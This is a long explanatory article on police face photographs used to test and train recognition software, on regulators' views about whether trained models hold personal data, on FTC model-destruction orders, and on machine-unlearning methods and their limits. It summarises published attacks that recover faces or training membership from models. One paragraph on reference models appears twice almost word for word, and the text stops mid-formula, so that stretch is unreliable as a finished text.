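In the best documented test, held in Wiesbaden in 2019, the Fraunhofer Institute for Computer Graphics Research (Fraunhofer IGD) compared four commercial face search systems for the German Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), which wanted to know whether such systems had overtaken its own. The BKA copied about five million frontal photographs of about three million people from INPOL-Z, the central police database, and replaced the police reference numbers with pseudonyms. Each system computed templates from nearly 4.8 million of these photographs, according to Fraunhofer IGD's *Evaluierung der Erkennungsgenauigkeit am Markt erhältlicher Gesichtsidentifizierungssysteme* (2019). In searches with 10,000 ordinary frontal photographs, the two best systems left the right person out of their first 100 candidates about 0.3% of the time.

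The photographs were used for testing, not training. The vendors installed their software and could adjust it after some functional checks, but they could not update it once the tests began. Testing still created new copies, because all four systems stored templates and three also stored thumbnails. If the BKA had been required to delete someone's photograph that autumn, staff would have needed the key linking pseudonyms to police numbers to find the copies.

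Matthias Marx, a spokesman for the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, revealed the test through a freedom of information request. He also wrote to the federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) in April 2021 and received an answer more than two years later. The BfDI's *Datenschutz beim Bundeskriminalamt (BKA)* (2023) called the use of personal data to test software problematic because it had no legal basis.

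The BKA argued that data protection law allowed the test and that avoiding errors in face recognition was important, according to heise online's *BKA on software tests with millions of police photos*. The BKA also told the regulator that the images had never left the authority and that Fraunhofer's employees could not inspect them. But Fraunhofer's report lists what appeared in the photographs that no system could process, including tattoos and the soles of shoes, so someone must have looked at those photographs, though it may have been BKA staff.

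Police photographed Janik Besendorf in 2018 over an alleged trespass, and in September 2025 he sued the BKA in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. heise online's *Biometric tests with police data* reports that he plans to decide after the case whether to ask for his photographs to be deleted, because deletion could destroy his evidence.

British police have used custody images in the same way. In 2022 the Metropolitan Police supplied about 180,000 of them, showing some 116,000 people, to enlarge the gallery in a test of NEC's software. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, explained that police could reuse the test data for other algorithms. The same collection was then used to test Cognitec's software, IDEMIA's algorithm (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) and Corsight's algorithm (National Physical Laboratory, 2026).

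The people in these tests were not equally protected. About 400 volunteers, mostly hired extras and police cadets, gave informed consent. The Metropolitan Police keep a table matching the volunteers' names to their test numbers so that the volunteers can exercise their data rights, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The same report describes the custody images by sex, ethnicity and age, but not by whether the person was convicted. Those images came from the force whose retention policy the High Court had declared unlawful ten years earlier.

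People are easy to remove from a test set if somebody checks for them. Mansfield's team worried that a volunteer might also appear among the custody images, which would complicate a later request to withdraw, so they checked six suspiciously high similarity scores and removed four people. This check does not tell them when a police force has deleted a custody image for other reasons. The Home Office told a UK parliamentary committee that when a force deletes an image from its own system, the copy on the Police National Database is also deleted, but deleting the database copy does not delete the force's. A separate test set needs its own link to the forces' systems. The Home Office's summary of the IDEMIA test does not identify the photographs used to compare bidders' algorithms.

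### Training on police photographs

The clearest evidence that models have been trained on arrest photographs comes from the United States, where these photographs are often public records. Researchers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington assembled a collection of them called MORPH. Its best-known release contains about 55,000 photographs of more than 13,000 people. Computer scientists have used the collection for years to train models that estimate age from a face.

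The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has distributed small sets of mugshots to researchers, including one of 3,248 photographs of 1,573 people and another of people who had been arrested more than once and had since died. Anyone who obtained those files could train a model on them. But in its large vendor tests, companies send NIST compiled software, which NIST runs on millions of mugshots. The companies never receive the photographs and so cannot train on them, which makes this arrangement much safer for anyone who may later have a right to deletion.

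European law has begun to permit training on police data without settling what happens to the resulting model. In January 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete large datasets about people whom Europol had not linked to crime. A few months later, lawmakers amended Europol's founding regulation to give the agency more room to keep such data and to let it use personal data in research projects, including to train algorithms. When a project ends, Europol must delete the data and keep a description of how it trained and tested the algorithm, but the regulation does not require it to delete the algorithm. This does not show that Europol has trained a face model on police photographs.

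Germany may go further. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), would let the BKA develop, test and train IT products, including "self-learning systems", on personal data it already holds. The BKA could do this where its work requires it, particularly if it needs unaltered data or if anonymising the data would take disproportionate effort. Material from the most intrusive methods, such as bugging a home, could not be used for training. The BKA could also pass data to companies in Germany, in other EU countries and, under further conditions, elsewhere, but the companies could use it only for the permitted purpose.

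The same bill would require the BKA to delete data from face searches of the internet immediately after the comparison, unless they produced a lead. Its two paragraphs on training have no deletion clause. The BKA's general rules would presumably still govern the original photograph, but a company could finish training on it the day before the BKA deleted it, and the bill has no rule for what either of them should then do with the model.

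Critics have concentrated on the scale of the power. Humanistische Union's *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zu den Gesetzentwürfen zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit*, a joint statement by civil society groups, objects that the BKA could train on nearly all its data, including biometric data and information about witnesses. Köver's *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (2026) reports that almost every expert from outside the police wanted changes at a parliamentary hearing on 21 September 2026. Pia Sombetzki of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch said the bill's deletion duties would have no practical effect, though she was talking about the internet searches. *Beide Klagen 2027 ermöglichen!* (2026), an end-of-year appeal by the civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, asked for €50,000 to fund a constitutional complaint against the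 package, which was still a plan at the time.

### When a model counts as personal data

Suppose a supplier has trained a model on Owen Tarrant's custody image and he asks for deletion. His right clearly covers the supplier's copy of the photograph. In European law, whether it also covers the model depends on whether the model contains personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person.

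In a July 2024 discussion paper, the data protection authority in Hamburg concluded that the duty to delete personal data does not reach large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It argued that such a model stores fragments of words and the statistical relations between them, which no longer refer to anyone in particular. In its view, storing the model is therefore not processing personal data, and nobody can ask for their data to be erased from it. It added that people keep their rights over what a user types in and what the chatbot produces, and that training a model unlawfully would not by itself make its later use unlawful.

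The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, disagreed in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. It concluded that regulators cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must examine each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract training data about a person directly from it and the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident, are both "insignificant". Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. The developer must document its claim of anonymity, including how the model withstood known attacks.

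The Board also said that if the training was unlawful, a regulator can order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the regulator can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. But if the developer shows that the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, does not apply to its later use, even if the developer should never have had the photographs.

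The Hamburg reasoning applies poorly to face models. Its first step holds, because a face model stores no photographs, just as a language model stores no sentences. But the authority also relied on words being shared by everybody and meaning little in isolation, whereas a face template is computed to single out one person. Under the Board's test, the supplier would have to show what someone with the model could learn about the people in its training set.

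The Board's opinion is not binding in Britain, but the ICO's guidance on AI and data protection takes a similar position. A developer who erases one person's training data does not normally have to erase the model, unless the model contains the data or can be used to infer them. The guidance distinguishes models that contain personal data by design, because they store some training examples, from models that leak such data by accident. Tarrant could therefore win deletion of the photograph but not of the model, and the outcome would depend on technical evidence that only the supplier is likely to have.

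The French regulator, the CNIL, published recommendations in 2025 that put more of the work on developers. It expects them to try to extract personal data from their own models and record the results. Where a model is not anonymous, a person can object to their data being in it or ask for its erasure, and retraining is one way to comply. The CNIL accepts that retraining can be disproportionate, in which case filters on the model's output may be enough. Filters suit a chatbot, which can refuse to discuss a named person, but they work badly for a face model because the software would have to recognise Tarrant's face to refuse it. The supplier would therefore have to keep a template of his face despite his request for erasure.

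California's Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, states that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The state's privacy law lets consumers ask businesses to delete their information, but it does not bind police. It is also unclear whether the wording covers face models. These output a template of whatever photograph the user supplies, which may not count as outputting information about somebody in the training set.

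In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if someone else does. A supplier holding unnamed photographs might then argue that it held no personal data, although that argument would be weak for photographs of faces, because face search engines can help identify people. The EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers in February 2026 not to adopt the new definition.

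Another proposed amendment would allow leftover sensitive data, including biometric data used for identification, in the development of AI. A developer who found such data in a dataset or a model would have to remove them. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to stop the model from using them in its output or disclosing them. The Commission wrote this exception for sensitive data that get into datasets or models despite precautions, so it would hardly help a company that collects faces to recognise them. But it shows how a legislature might write a deletion duty for models that accepts suppression instead of removal.

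### What someone can recover from a face model

All the regulators except Hamburg's focus on whether anyone can extract training data from a model. Researchers have recovered faces in several ways, but the results prove different things.

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, attacked models that recognised a fixed set of 40 people. For any photograph, such a model returns a confidence score for each named person. The attacker began with a blank image and changed its pixels step by step to raise the score for a chosen name. This produced a blurred but recognisable face. In the best case, people shown the picture chose the right person from a line-up 95% of the time.

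This attack needs a model that has one output for each person it was trained on and that reports fine-grained confidences. In tests, rounding the confidences made the recovered images useless. The software that British police use doesn't give an output for each training subject, because it has no list of them to query.

During training, however, such a list usually exists. A common recipe for training face models, called ArcFace, gives every person in the training set an arrow w of the same length as a template. For a photograph of person y, training reduces this loss:

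L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

Here θ_y is the angle between the photograph's template and the right person's arrow, and the sum runs over the angles θ_j to everybody else's arrows. The constant s sets the scale, and the margin m makes the task harder. The loss falls when the template moves closer to its own arrow and away from the others. By the end of training, Tarrant's arrow points in roughly the average direction of his templates. The arrow is practically a template of him, stored in a numbered row that the supplier's label file links to his photographs.

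The supplier needs these arrows only for training and normally leaves them out of the product, so the shipped model contains only the shared parameters. The complete training file also contains something close to a template for each person, which the ICO would call personal data by design. A deletion duty that covers templates should cover these arrows too. A supplier can erase one person's arrow in seconds, but this does not remove the photograph's effect on the shared parameters.

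A face template can be turned back into an image of the face. Mai, Cao, Yuen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, trained a neural network to reconstruct face images from templates, then tested whether a face recognition system would accept the results. With the system set to wrongly accept one impostor in a thousand, it accepted 95% of the reconstructed images when comparing them with the photograph the template came from, and 58% when comparing them with a different photograph of the same person.

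Their work settles the status of the gallery, because a police force that deletes a photograph but keeps the template still has something from which a competent programmer can reconstruct the person's face. It does not show that the model has memorised its training set, because the attacker starts with a template. The journal version of *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports a method that generated recognisable faces from arrows and templates using only the trained model, and it worked for people outside the training data as well as those inside it. If an attack works equally well on people the model was not trained on, its success cannot be evidence of what the model learned from Tarrant.

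The evidence that models store photographs is stronger for image generators. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested Stable Diffusion, which produces pictures from written descriptions. They took the captions of the 350,000 most frequently repeated images in its training set and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in total. An automatic comparison found 94 near-exact copies of training images, many of them photographs of recognisable people.

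That is a success rate of about one in 3,700, on images chosen because they were the most likely to have been memorised. The main condition for extraction was that an image appeared repeatedly in the training data. An attacker also needed the right caption and a way to tell copied pictures from invented ones. Models trained on smaller sets leaked more. The same researchers extracted more than a thousand images from a model trained on 50,000 small pictures. A police agency that trained an image generator on a few tens of thousands of custody images, for example to produce artificial faces for line-ups, would therefore face a greater risk of leaks.

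These attacks do not show whether a person can be recovered from a commercial face search model that ships without its training arrows. Membership inference, which tests whether a given photograph was in the training set, requires less information than reconstruction, so it may succeed where reconstruction fails. The European Board lists it among the attacks a developer should consider. It could matter to Tarrant even if his face could not be reconstructed, because learning that his photograph was in a training set of arrest photographs would reveal that police had once arrested him.

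### Orders to delete a model

American regulators have avoided deciding what a model contains. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, orders a company to destroy a model because the company built it with data it should not have used. The FTC first included algorithms in a deletion order in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook profiles.

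The case closest to police photographs is that of Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever and settled with the FTC in 2021. According to the FTC's complaint, the company combined millions of facial images from users' pictures with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses under the name Paravision. The complaint also alleged that Everalbum misled many users about when it would apply face recognition to their photographs, and that it kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them.

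The FTC gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photographs and videos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had 90 days to delete face templates made without express consent and to destroy any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. It had to send a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, confirming that it had met each requirement. Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the company would have to "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

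Paravision said it had already released a new model in September 2020 that used no data from Ever's users. It had therefore paid for retraining before the order arrived, and the order removed only the older versions. Deleting the model is the only remedy in the record that certainly reaches the parameters. The only public evidence that Paravision did so is the company's own sworn statement, which carries criminal penalties if false.

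| Company | Announced | What it had to destroy besides the data | Time allowed | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | January 2021 | models built with users' biometric information | 90 days | sworn statement |
| WW | March 2022 | models built with children's data | 90 days | sworn statement |
| Rite Aid | December 2023 | data, models and algorithms derived from shoppers' images | 45 days | written statement |

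WW, formerly Weight Watchers, paid a $1.5 million penalty after its diet app Kurbo collected information from children under 13 without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC made Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that Ring's staff had reviewed unlawfully.

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the software repeatedly flagged innocent customers. The FTC banned the company from using the technology for security for five years. Rite Aid had bought its software, so it probably had few models of its own to destroy. The FTC therefore also required it to trace the third parties that had received its images, tell them to delete the images and anything derived from them, and ask for written confirmation. Police would need to do the same, because a force that passes custody images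 to a supplier has no access to the supplier's training files.

In all these cases the company had obtained or used the data improperly from the start. The FTC has not ordered anyone to destroy a model on the ground that lawfully collected training data later reached the end of a retention period. Most police deletion duties cover records that were lawfully collected but can no longer be kept. The American reasoning therefore gives no clear ground for an order against a model that a supplier trained on Tarrant's photograph before police dropped the case against him. The ground is much stronger if training took place years after police should have deleted the photograph.

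European regulators took a narrower approach to Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs from the internet and sold police a search engine for faces. In January 2021 the Hamburg authority told it to delete the template of one complainant, Matthias Marx, who later questioned the BKA's test. The order did not cover the photographs Clearview had used to compute the template, so the company could have computed it again.

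Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands later fined Clearview between €20 million and €30.5 million each, and the first three also ordered it to delete data on people in their countries. The French regulator, the CNIL, gave Clearview two months to comply and prove that it had. Clearview sent no proof, so the CNIL added a penalty of €5.2 million in 2023. The ICO fined the company £7.5 million in 2022 and told it to delete the data of UK residents. A tribunal set this aside in 2023 because it thought the ICO lacked jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal ruled for the ICO in October 2025 and sent the case back.

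In these decisions, the regulators demanded that Clearview remove photographs and templates from its database, but not that it retrain or destroy the model that computes the templates. Even this deletion was difficult to prove, because a database of faces from the open internet does not record where people live. Clearview also had no staff or assets in Europe that a regulator could easily reach. A British police supplier would be more cooperative, because it would want further police contracts.

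### The batch argument applied to a model

In 2011 ministers proposed to treat unconvicted people's DNA profiles as deleted once laboratories had removed the names, although the numbers remained in mixed batch files. A face model's supplier could make the same argument, and parts of it would sound more plausible because the model has no barcode and no entry for Tarrant that an official could look up.

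The narrow reading of section 63Q would give the supplier some support by analogy. On that reading, a shipped model resembles a DNA profile that police may keep because the profile carries no identifying labels. The rule that police must destroy copies of fingerprints supports the opposite conclusion, also by analogy. Neither rule covers photographs, so in practice a court would turn to data protection law and ask, as the ICO does, whether anyone can infer the data from the model.

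The comparison with the laboratories helps the supplier less here. An inspector could confirm that a laboratory and a police force had both destroyed the lists linking barcodes to names. The supplier can likewise delete the photographs, the label file and the arrows from training. After that, Tarrant could be traced only through the parameters, but an inspector cannot see whether this is still possible. A photograph of Tarrant serves as the barcode, because anyone who has one can use it for a membership inference test, and the police will have a new one if they arrest him again.

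Brokenshire's answer to the barcode problem was that tracing someone would be illegal. Under the European Board's test, a legal ban may make an attack less likely, but the developer must still test whether the attack works. A British ban is also a weak defence when a supplier sells its software to customers abroad who are not subject to British law.

The supplier's best argument is that destroying the model to remove one photograph would be disproportionate, because it would be expensive and one photograph among millions probably has no measurable effect on the matches police receive. That is persuasive for one man's photograph, but much less so if the supplier trained on an entire police collection in which, by Fraser Sampson's estimate, several million images are unlawful. In that case a regulator could reasonably require a new model, although police still have no list of the photographs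 to leave out.

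## Mathematical definitions of removing a record from a model

A supplier who deletes some training photographs but wants to keep the model needs to know what counts as removing them from the model too. Computer scientists define removal by comparing the altered model with one retrained without those photographs.

Training starts from random parameter values and processes the photographs in random batches, so two runs on the same data end with different parameters. The supplier therefore has no single retrained model to match, so the definitions compare the probabilities of all the models that could result.

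### Exact unlearning

Let D be the training set, F the forget set and D∖F the records that remain. A is the training procedure, and A(D) is the model it produces from D. U is the unlearning procedure, which takes that model and both sets and returns a changed model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, required the two routes to have identical distributions. For every set T of possible models:

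P(U(A(D), D, F) ∈ T) = P(A(D∖F) ∈ T)

The left side is the probability that training on all the data and then unlearning produces a model in T, and the right side is the probability that training without the forget set does. Any test for a deleted record sorts models into those that seem to contain a trace of it and those that don't. If the equation holds, each group has the same probability under both procedures, so no test can tell the procedures apart better than guessing.

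Retraining satisfies this definition automatically. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) point out in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* that removal is also trivial for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its examples and answers by finding the closest one. A face search gallery works the same way, so once police delete Owen Tarrant's photograph and template, the gallery is exactly what it would have been without him. Models computed from a few totals are nearly as simple, because a program can subtract one record's contribution from each total. A neural network has no such totals, since each training step depends on the parameters that all earlier steps produced.

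The definition describes a procedure, so one finished model doesn't show whether the procedure meets it, just as one roll of a die doesn't show whether the die is fair. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) similarly concludes that definitions anchored to a retrained model are generally not auditable.

### Certified removal

Exact unlearning takes a lot of computation for large networks, so researchers have relaxed the definition. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu et al., 2025) distinguishes methods that bring the parameters close to those of a retrained model from methods that make the model behave similarly to the retrained one on chosen inputs.

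Having parameters close to those of a model retrained without a record does not guarantee that the record's influence is gone. Guo and colleagues construct a small linear model in which one weight is zero unless a particular record was in the training set. Suppose the record raised that weight to 5 and an unlearning procedure reduces it to 0.001. The parameters are now very close to the retrained ones, but anyone who sees 0.001 instead of 0 knows that the record was there. Similar behaviour is not a guarantee either, because two models can agree on the tested inputs and differ on others.

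Guo and colleagues therefore put a limit on probabilities, which they call certified removal. For every set T of possible models, both of these must hold:

P(unlearned model in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in T) + δ

P(retrained model in T) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model in T) + δ

The number ε (epsilon), which is zero or larger, limits how much more likely any result can be on one route than on the other. The limit is a factor of e^ε, which is 1 at ε = 0 and about 2.72 at ε = 1. The number δ (delta) is a small probability added to this limit to allow for rare results that break it, as *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) explains. When both are zero, the definition becomes exact unlearning.

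Even a small δ can matter. A procedure that fully exposed a deleted photograph once in 100,000 runs would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.00001. If a supplier processed a million deletion requests separately and certified each at that δ, the certificates would allow about ten complete failures.

### The bound as evidence

Suppose Tarrant's lawyer hires an expert to test whether a model contains a trace of his photograph. The test wrongly gives a positive result for 1% of models trained without the photograph. Let T be the set of models that test positive. If the supplier has unlearned the photograph with ε = 1, the first inequality limits the chance of a positive result to 2.72 × 1%, or about 2.7%, plus δ. Without unlearning, a good test might have detected the photograph far more often.

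The second inequality limits the chance of a negative result in the same way, and it is the stricter of the two when ε is large. The table shows the highest detection rate that both inequalities allow with δ set to zero.

| ε | Most a test can detect with 1% false alarms | Most a test can detect with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 27% |
| 3 | 20% | 96% |
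| 5 | 99.3% | 99.4% |

A certificate with ε = 5 gives a court almost no assurance, although the term "certified" covers it as well as one with ε = 0.1. In both cases, ε sets an upper limit on how well a test can distinguish the model from one retrained without the record, and real tests may perform much worse.

The bound also limits what a positive result can prove. If someone initially thought it equally likely that the supplier had trained on the photograph and later unlearned it, or had never used it, no test result at ε = 1 could make them more than 73% confident that the supplier had trained on it, again leaving out δ.

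The limit, unlike a list of failed attacks, covers tests that nobody has invented yet and experts with full access to the parameters. But it holds only if the proof's assumptions are true and the supplier ran the procedure correctly.

### What the bound leaves out

The guarantee covers only the records in the forget set. If the supplier also collected a holiday photograph of Tarrant from the internet, that picture stays in the remaining data, and the retrained model would have learned from it too. An expert could then correctly conclude that the supplier trained the model on Tarrant's face, even though the certificate for his custody image would still be valid.

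Duplicates create the same problem. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) compares training to building a Lego castle with borrowed bricks. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants a brick back, the builder could return the other friend's unused brick and leave the castle unchanged. If a police force sent a supplier the same photograph twice, under two reference numbers, unlearning one entry would leave nearly all of the photograph's effect in place, so the forget set has to list every copy.

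The certificate also does not cover copies outside the new model, including the gallery, backups and the old version that police forces still have installed. "The model" needs a definition too, because a valid certificate for the shipped parameters would not cover Tarrant's ArcFace vector in the training file.

The reference model can also vary. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) allows comparison with any procedure that has no access to the forget set. Its own method compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same unlearning steps, including their random noise. The phrase "indistinguishable from a model trained without the data" can therefore refer to different models, and a lawyer who reads it should ask which one is meant.

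The reference model can also vary. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) allows comparison with any procedure that has no access to the forget set. For its own method, the paper compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same unlearning steps, including the random noise they add. A lawyer who reads "indistinguishable from a model trained without the data" therefore needs to know which reference model was used.

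### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way of training that makes exact unlearning cheaper, called SISA after its four parts:

1. Sharding: the supplier divides the training set at random into equal parts, called shards, and puts each record in only one of them.
2. Isolation: it trains a separate model on each shard and passes nothing between them, so a record influences only one model.
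3. Slicing: within each shard, it adds the records in portions and saves the model's parameters before each new portion.
4. Aggregation: to answer a query, it runs all the models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.

To unlearn a record, the supplier deletes it from its shard and slice, restores the parameters saved just before training on that slice, and retrains only that shard's model from there. It must also destroy the parameters saved later in the original training, because the record influenced those too.

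With 20 shards, one request affects 5% of the training data. Slicing reduces the work further, but only to about two thirds of the cost of retraining the shard on average, because the record may be in an early slice. The saving shrinks quickly when requests arrive together. If K requests fall at random on S shards, the expected share of shards that need retraining is:

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

| Requests handled together | Expected share of 20 shards to retrain |
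|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 100 | more than 99% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that the benefit of sharding disappears at about three requests per shard, which is 60 requests here. The 21 deletion applications that police in Northern Ireland received in eleven months would already affect about 66% of the shards if a supplier handled them together. Handling them one at a time would take more computation, roughly as much as one full retraining.

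The police case has the advantage that many deletions are predictable. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping records that people are likely to want removed, so that deletions affect fewer shards. A supplier could put photographs from undecided cases in one shard, or order the slices so that photographs with the earliest review dates come last. This requires case outcomes and dates, which police systems often lack. Bourtoule and colleagues also warn that such grouping may make predictions less fair, since the people in one shard may differ from everyone else.

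More shards reduce the retraining needed for each deletion but give each model less data to learn from. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on simple tasks but by far more on a difficult one with a thousand categories. A face model would probably be a difficult case, because training needs several photographs of each person. If the supplier scattered one person's photographs across 20 shards, most models would have no pair to learn from. Keeping each person's photographs together would avoid this, and a deletion request would then affect only one shard. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) applies the method to removing a whole category of examples, which in a face model means one person.

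Face search requires extra work that the image classification tests do not. Templates from different models are not comparable, so the software would need 20 templates for every photograph in the gallery and would have to combine 20 similarity scores. After retraining the model for one shard, police would have to recompute its templates for more than 16 million searchable photographs.

Sharded training has to be in place before the first deletion request, because a supplier who trained one model on all the data cannot divide its parameters into shards afterwards. The supplier also needs a lineage record, a log of which records went into which datasets, copies and models. Without one, it cannot find the shard that contains Tarrant's data.

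### The Newton step for simpler models

In Guo and colleagues' method, the supplier instead corrects the parameters directly with a single calculation. The method works for linear models with a convex loss, which is shaped like one bowl and so has no separate valleys where training could settle. It also needs regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, which makes the sides of the bowl steeper and ensures a single lowest point.

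Training finds that lowest point. Removing a record changes the shape of the bowl slightly and moves the lowest point. A Newton step, named after Isaac Newton, estimates the new position from the slope and the curvature at the old one:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here w* stands for the trained parameters and w⁻ for the corrected ones. Δ is the removed record's contribution to the slope of the loss, and H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss on the remaining records.

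Suppose a model has one parameter, and training chooses the value that minimises the sum of its squared distances to 2, 4 and 9. The best value is their average, 5. At 5, the squared distance to 9 has a slope of 2 × (5 − 9) = −8, and the squared distances to the other two numbers have a total curvature of 2 + 2 = 4. The step that removes the 9 adds the slope divided by the curvature, which gives 5 + (−8)/4 = 3, the average of 2 and 4. The result is exact because the curvature of a squared distance is the same everywhere.

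Other losses curve differently in different places, so the step lands slightly away from the new lowest point. Guo and colleagues proved a limit on the slope that remains there:

remaining slope ≤ 4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

In this formula, n is the number of training records, λ is the regularisation strength, C is the steepest slope one record can contribute, and γ measures how quickly the curvature changes. Doubling the training set roughly halves the limit, and doubling λ reduces it to a quarter.

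Even a tiny remaining slope could reveal the deleted record by its direction, so the supplier adds a random term to the loss during the original training. This term hides slopes up to a certain size, which sets a removal budget. Each deletion uses some of the budget, and the supplier has to retrain when the total exceeds it. More noise allows more deletions but makes the model less accurate, and the supplier must choose the amount before it knows how many requests will come. Large batches use up the budget quickly because the worst-case limit on the remaining slope grows with the square of the number of records removed together. When the supplier removes records one at a time, the limit grows only in proportion to their number.

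Deep networks break the assumptions. Their loss has many valleys, so retraining without Tarrant's photograph might end in a different valley, which a small correction from the present one cannot reach. Where the loss curves downwards, the Newton step can move the parameters the wrong way. Training also usually stops before the slope is zero, although the proof assumes that it reaches the lowest point. The size of the Hessian is another obstacle, since a network with ten million parameters has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries.

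Guo and colleagues avoided these problems by applying the method only to the last layer of a network. In one test, the certificate did not cover the earlier layers, which came from a network trained on a billion Instagram photographs. They treated that data as public and outside the scope of removal requests. European regulators might not agree, since they ordered Clearview AI to delete data about people whose photographs it had copied from the open internet.

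Later work has refined the theory more than it has extended it to other kinds of loss. In *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026), the amount of computation depends mainly on the share of data removed and the strength of regularisation, and stricter values of ε and δ increase it only slightly. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that a second Newton step greatly reduces the error when a model has about as many parameters as training records. But *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) still relies on a bowl-shaped loss, and *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) leaves other losses to future research.

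### Why final parameters cannot prove unlearning

Suppose the supplier gives an inspector the new parameters and claims that training without Tarrant's data would have produced them. Thudi and colleagues argue that the parameters cannot prove this, because training on different datasets can produce the same parameters.

The argument starts from the fact that a training step averages the gradients in a batch. If each gradient were a single number, a batch containing Tarrant's photograph, with a gradient of 9, and another photograph, with a gradient of 1, would have an average of 5. Two other photographs with gradients of 4 and 6 have the same average and would change the parameters in the same way. Real gradients have millions of components, so a substitute batch matches only approximately. Larger batches make a close match easier to find, because their averages tend to be closer to the average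 for the whole training set. The chance that a batch's average is further than r from the training-set average is at most σ²/(b × r²), where b is the batch size and σ² measures how much individual gradients vary.

A dishonest supplier could find every step in its training log that used Tarrant's photograph and replace that step's batch with one that didn't. The edited log would describe training without him that produced the parameters the supplier already had. An inspector who repeated each step would find small differences, but would expect some because different computers round numbers differently. Thudi and colleagues found such substitute batches by random search in experiments on a small network that reads handwritten digits.

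Thudi and colleagues conclude that the same parameters can count as both trained on the photograph and trained without it. Unlearning can therefore only be a property of the procedure that produced the parameters, and someone outside the supplier has to check that the supplier followed it. This criticism is most damaging to methods that claim success because their parameters are close to retrained ones. Certified removal already compares procedures, but Thudi and colleagues add that someone must still verify that the supplier ran the certified one.

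The part about logs has since become weaker. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured ordinary rounding differences and found that the substitutes from existing attacks often produce errors several orders of magnitude larger, which an inspector with a strict tolerance would notice. An exact match may exist in theory, but finding one made of valid images appears very hard, and *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that data drawn at random, rather than engineered, will almost never produce one.

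This reply helps only an inspector who has the log, the saved parameters and the training data. The argument still applies fully to a supplier who hands over only the final model. An inspector at a DNA laboratory can examine the destruction procedure and then check the freezer for remaining samples, but an inspector of a model can learn only from the procedure. What an outsider would need to examine that procedure is a question of audit design.

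### Certified methods for neural networks

A supplier could try to avoid the problem by training with differential privacy, which adds noise throughout training so that no single record has much influence. Such a model needs no removal step. But the protection is weaker for a group of records. Under the standard rule that Koloskova and colleagues apply, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records. Ten photographs at ε = 1 each would have a joint ε of 10, which is too weak to be useful as evidence.

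Koloskova and colleagues instead add noise only when a deletion request arrives. Their method starts from the trained model and continues training on the remaining data. First the program shrinks the parameters, if necessary, so that their overall length is at most a fixed radius. Then it repeats one step:

x_new = x − γ × (clip(g) + λx) + noise

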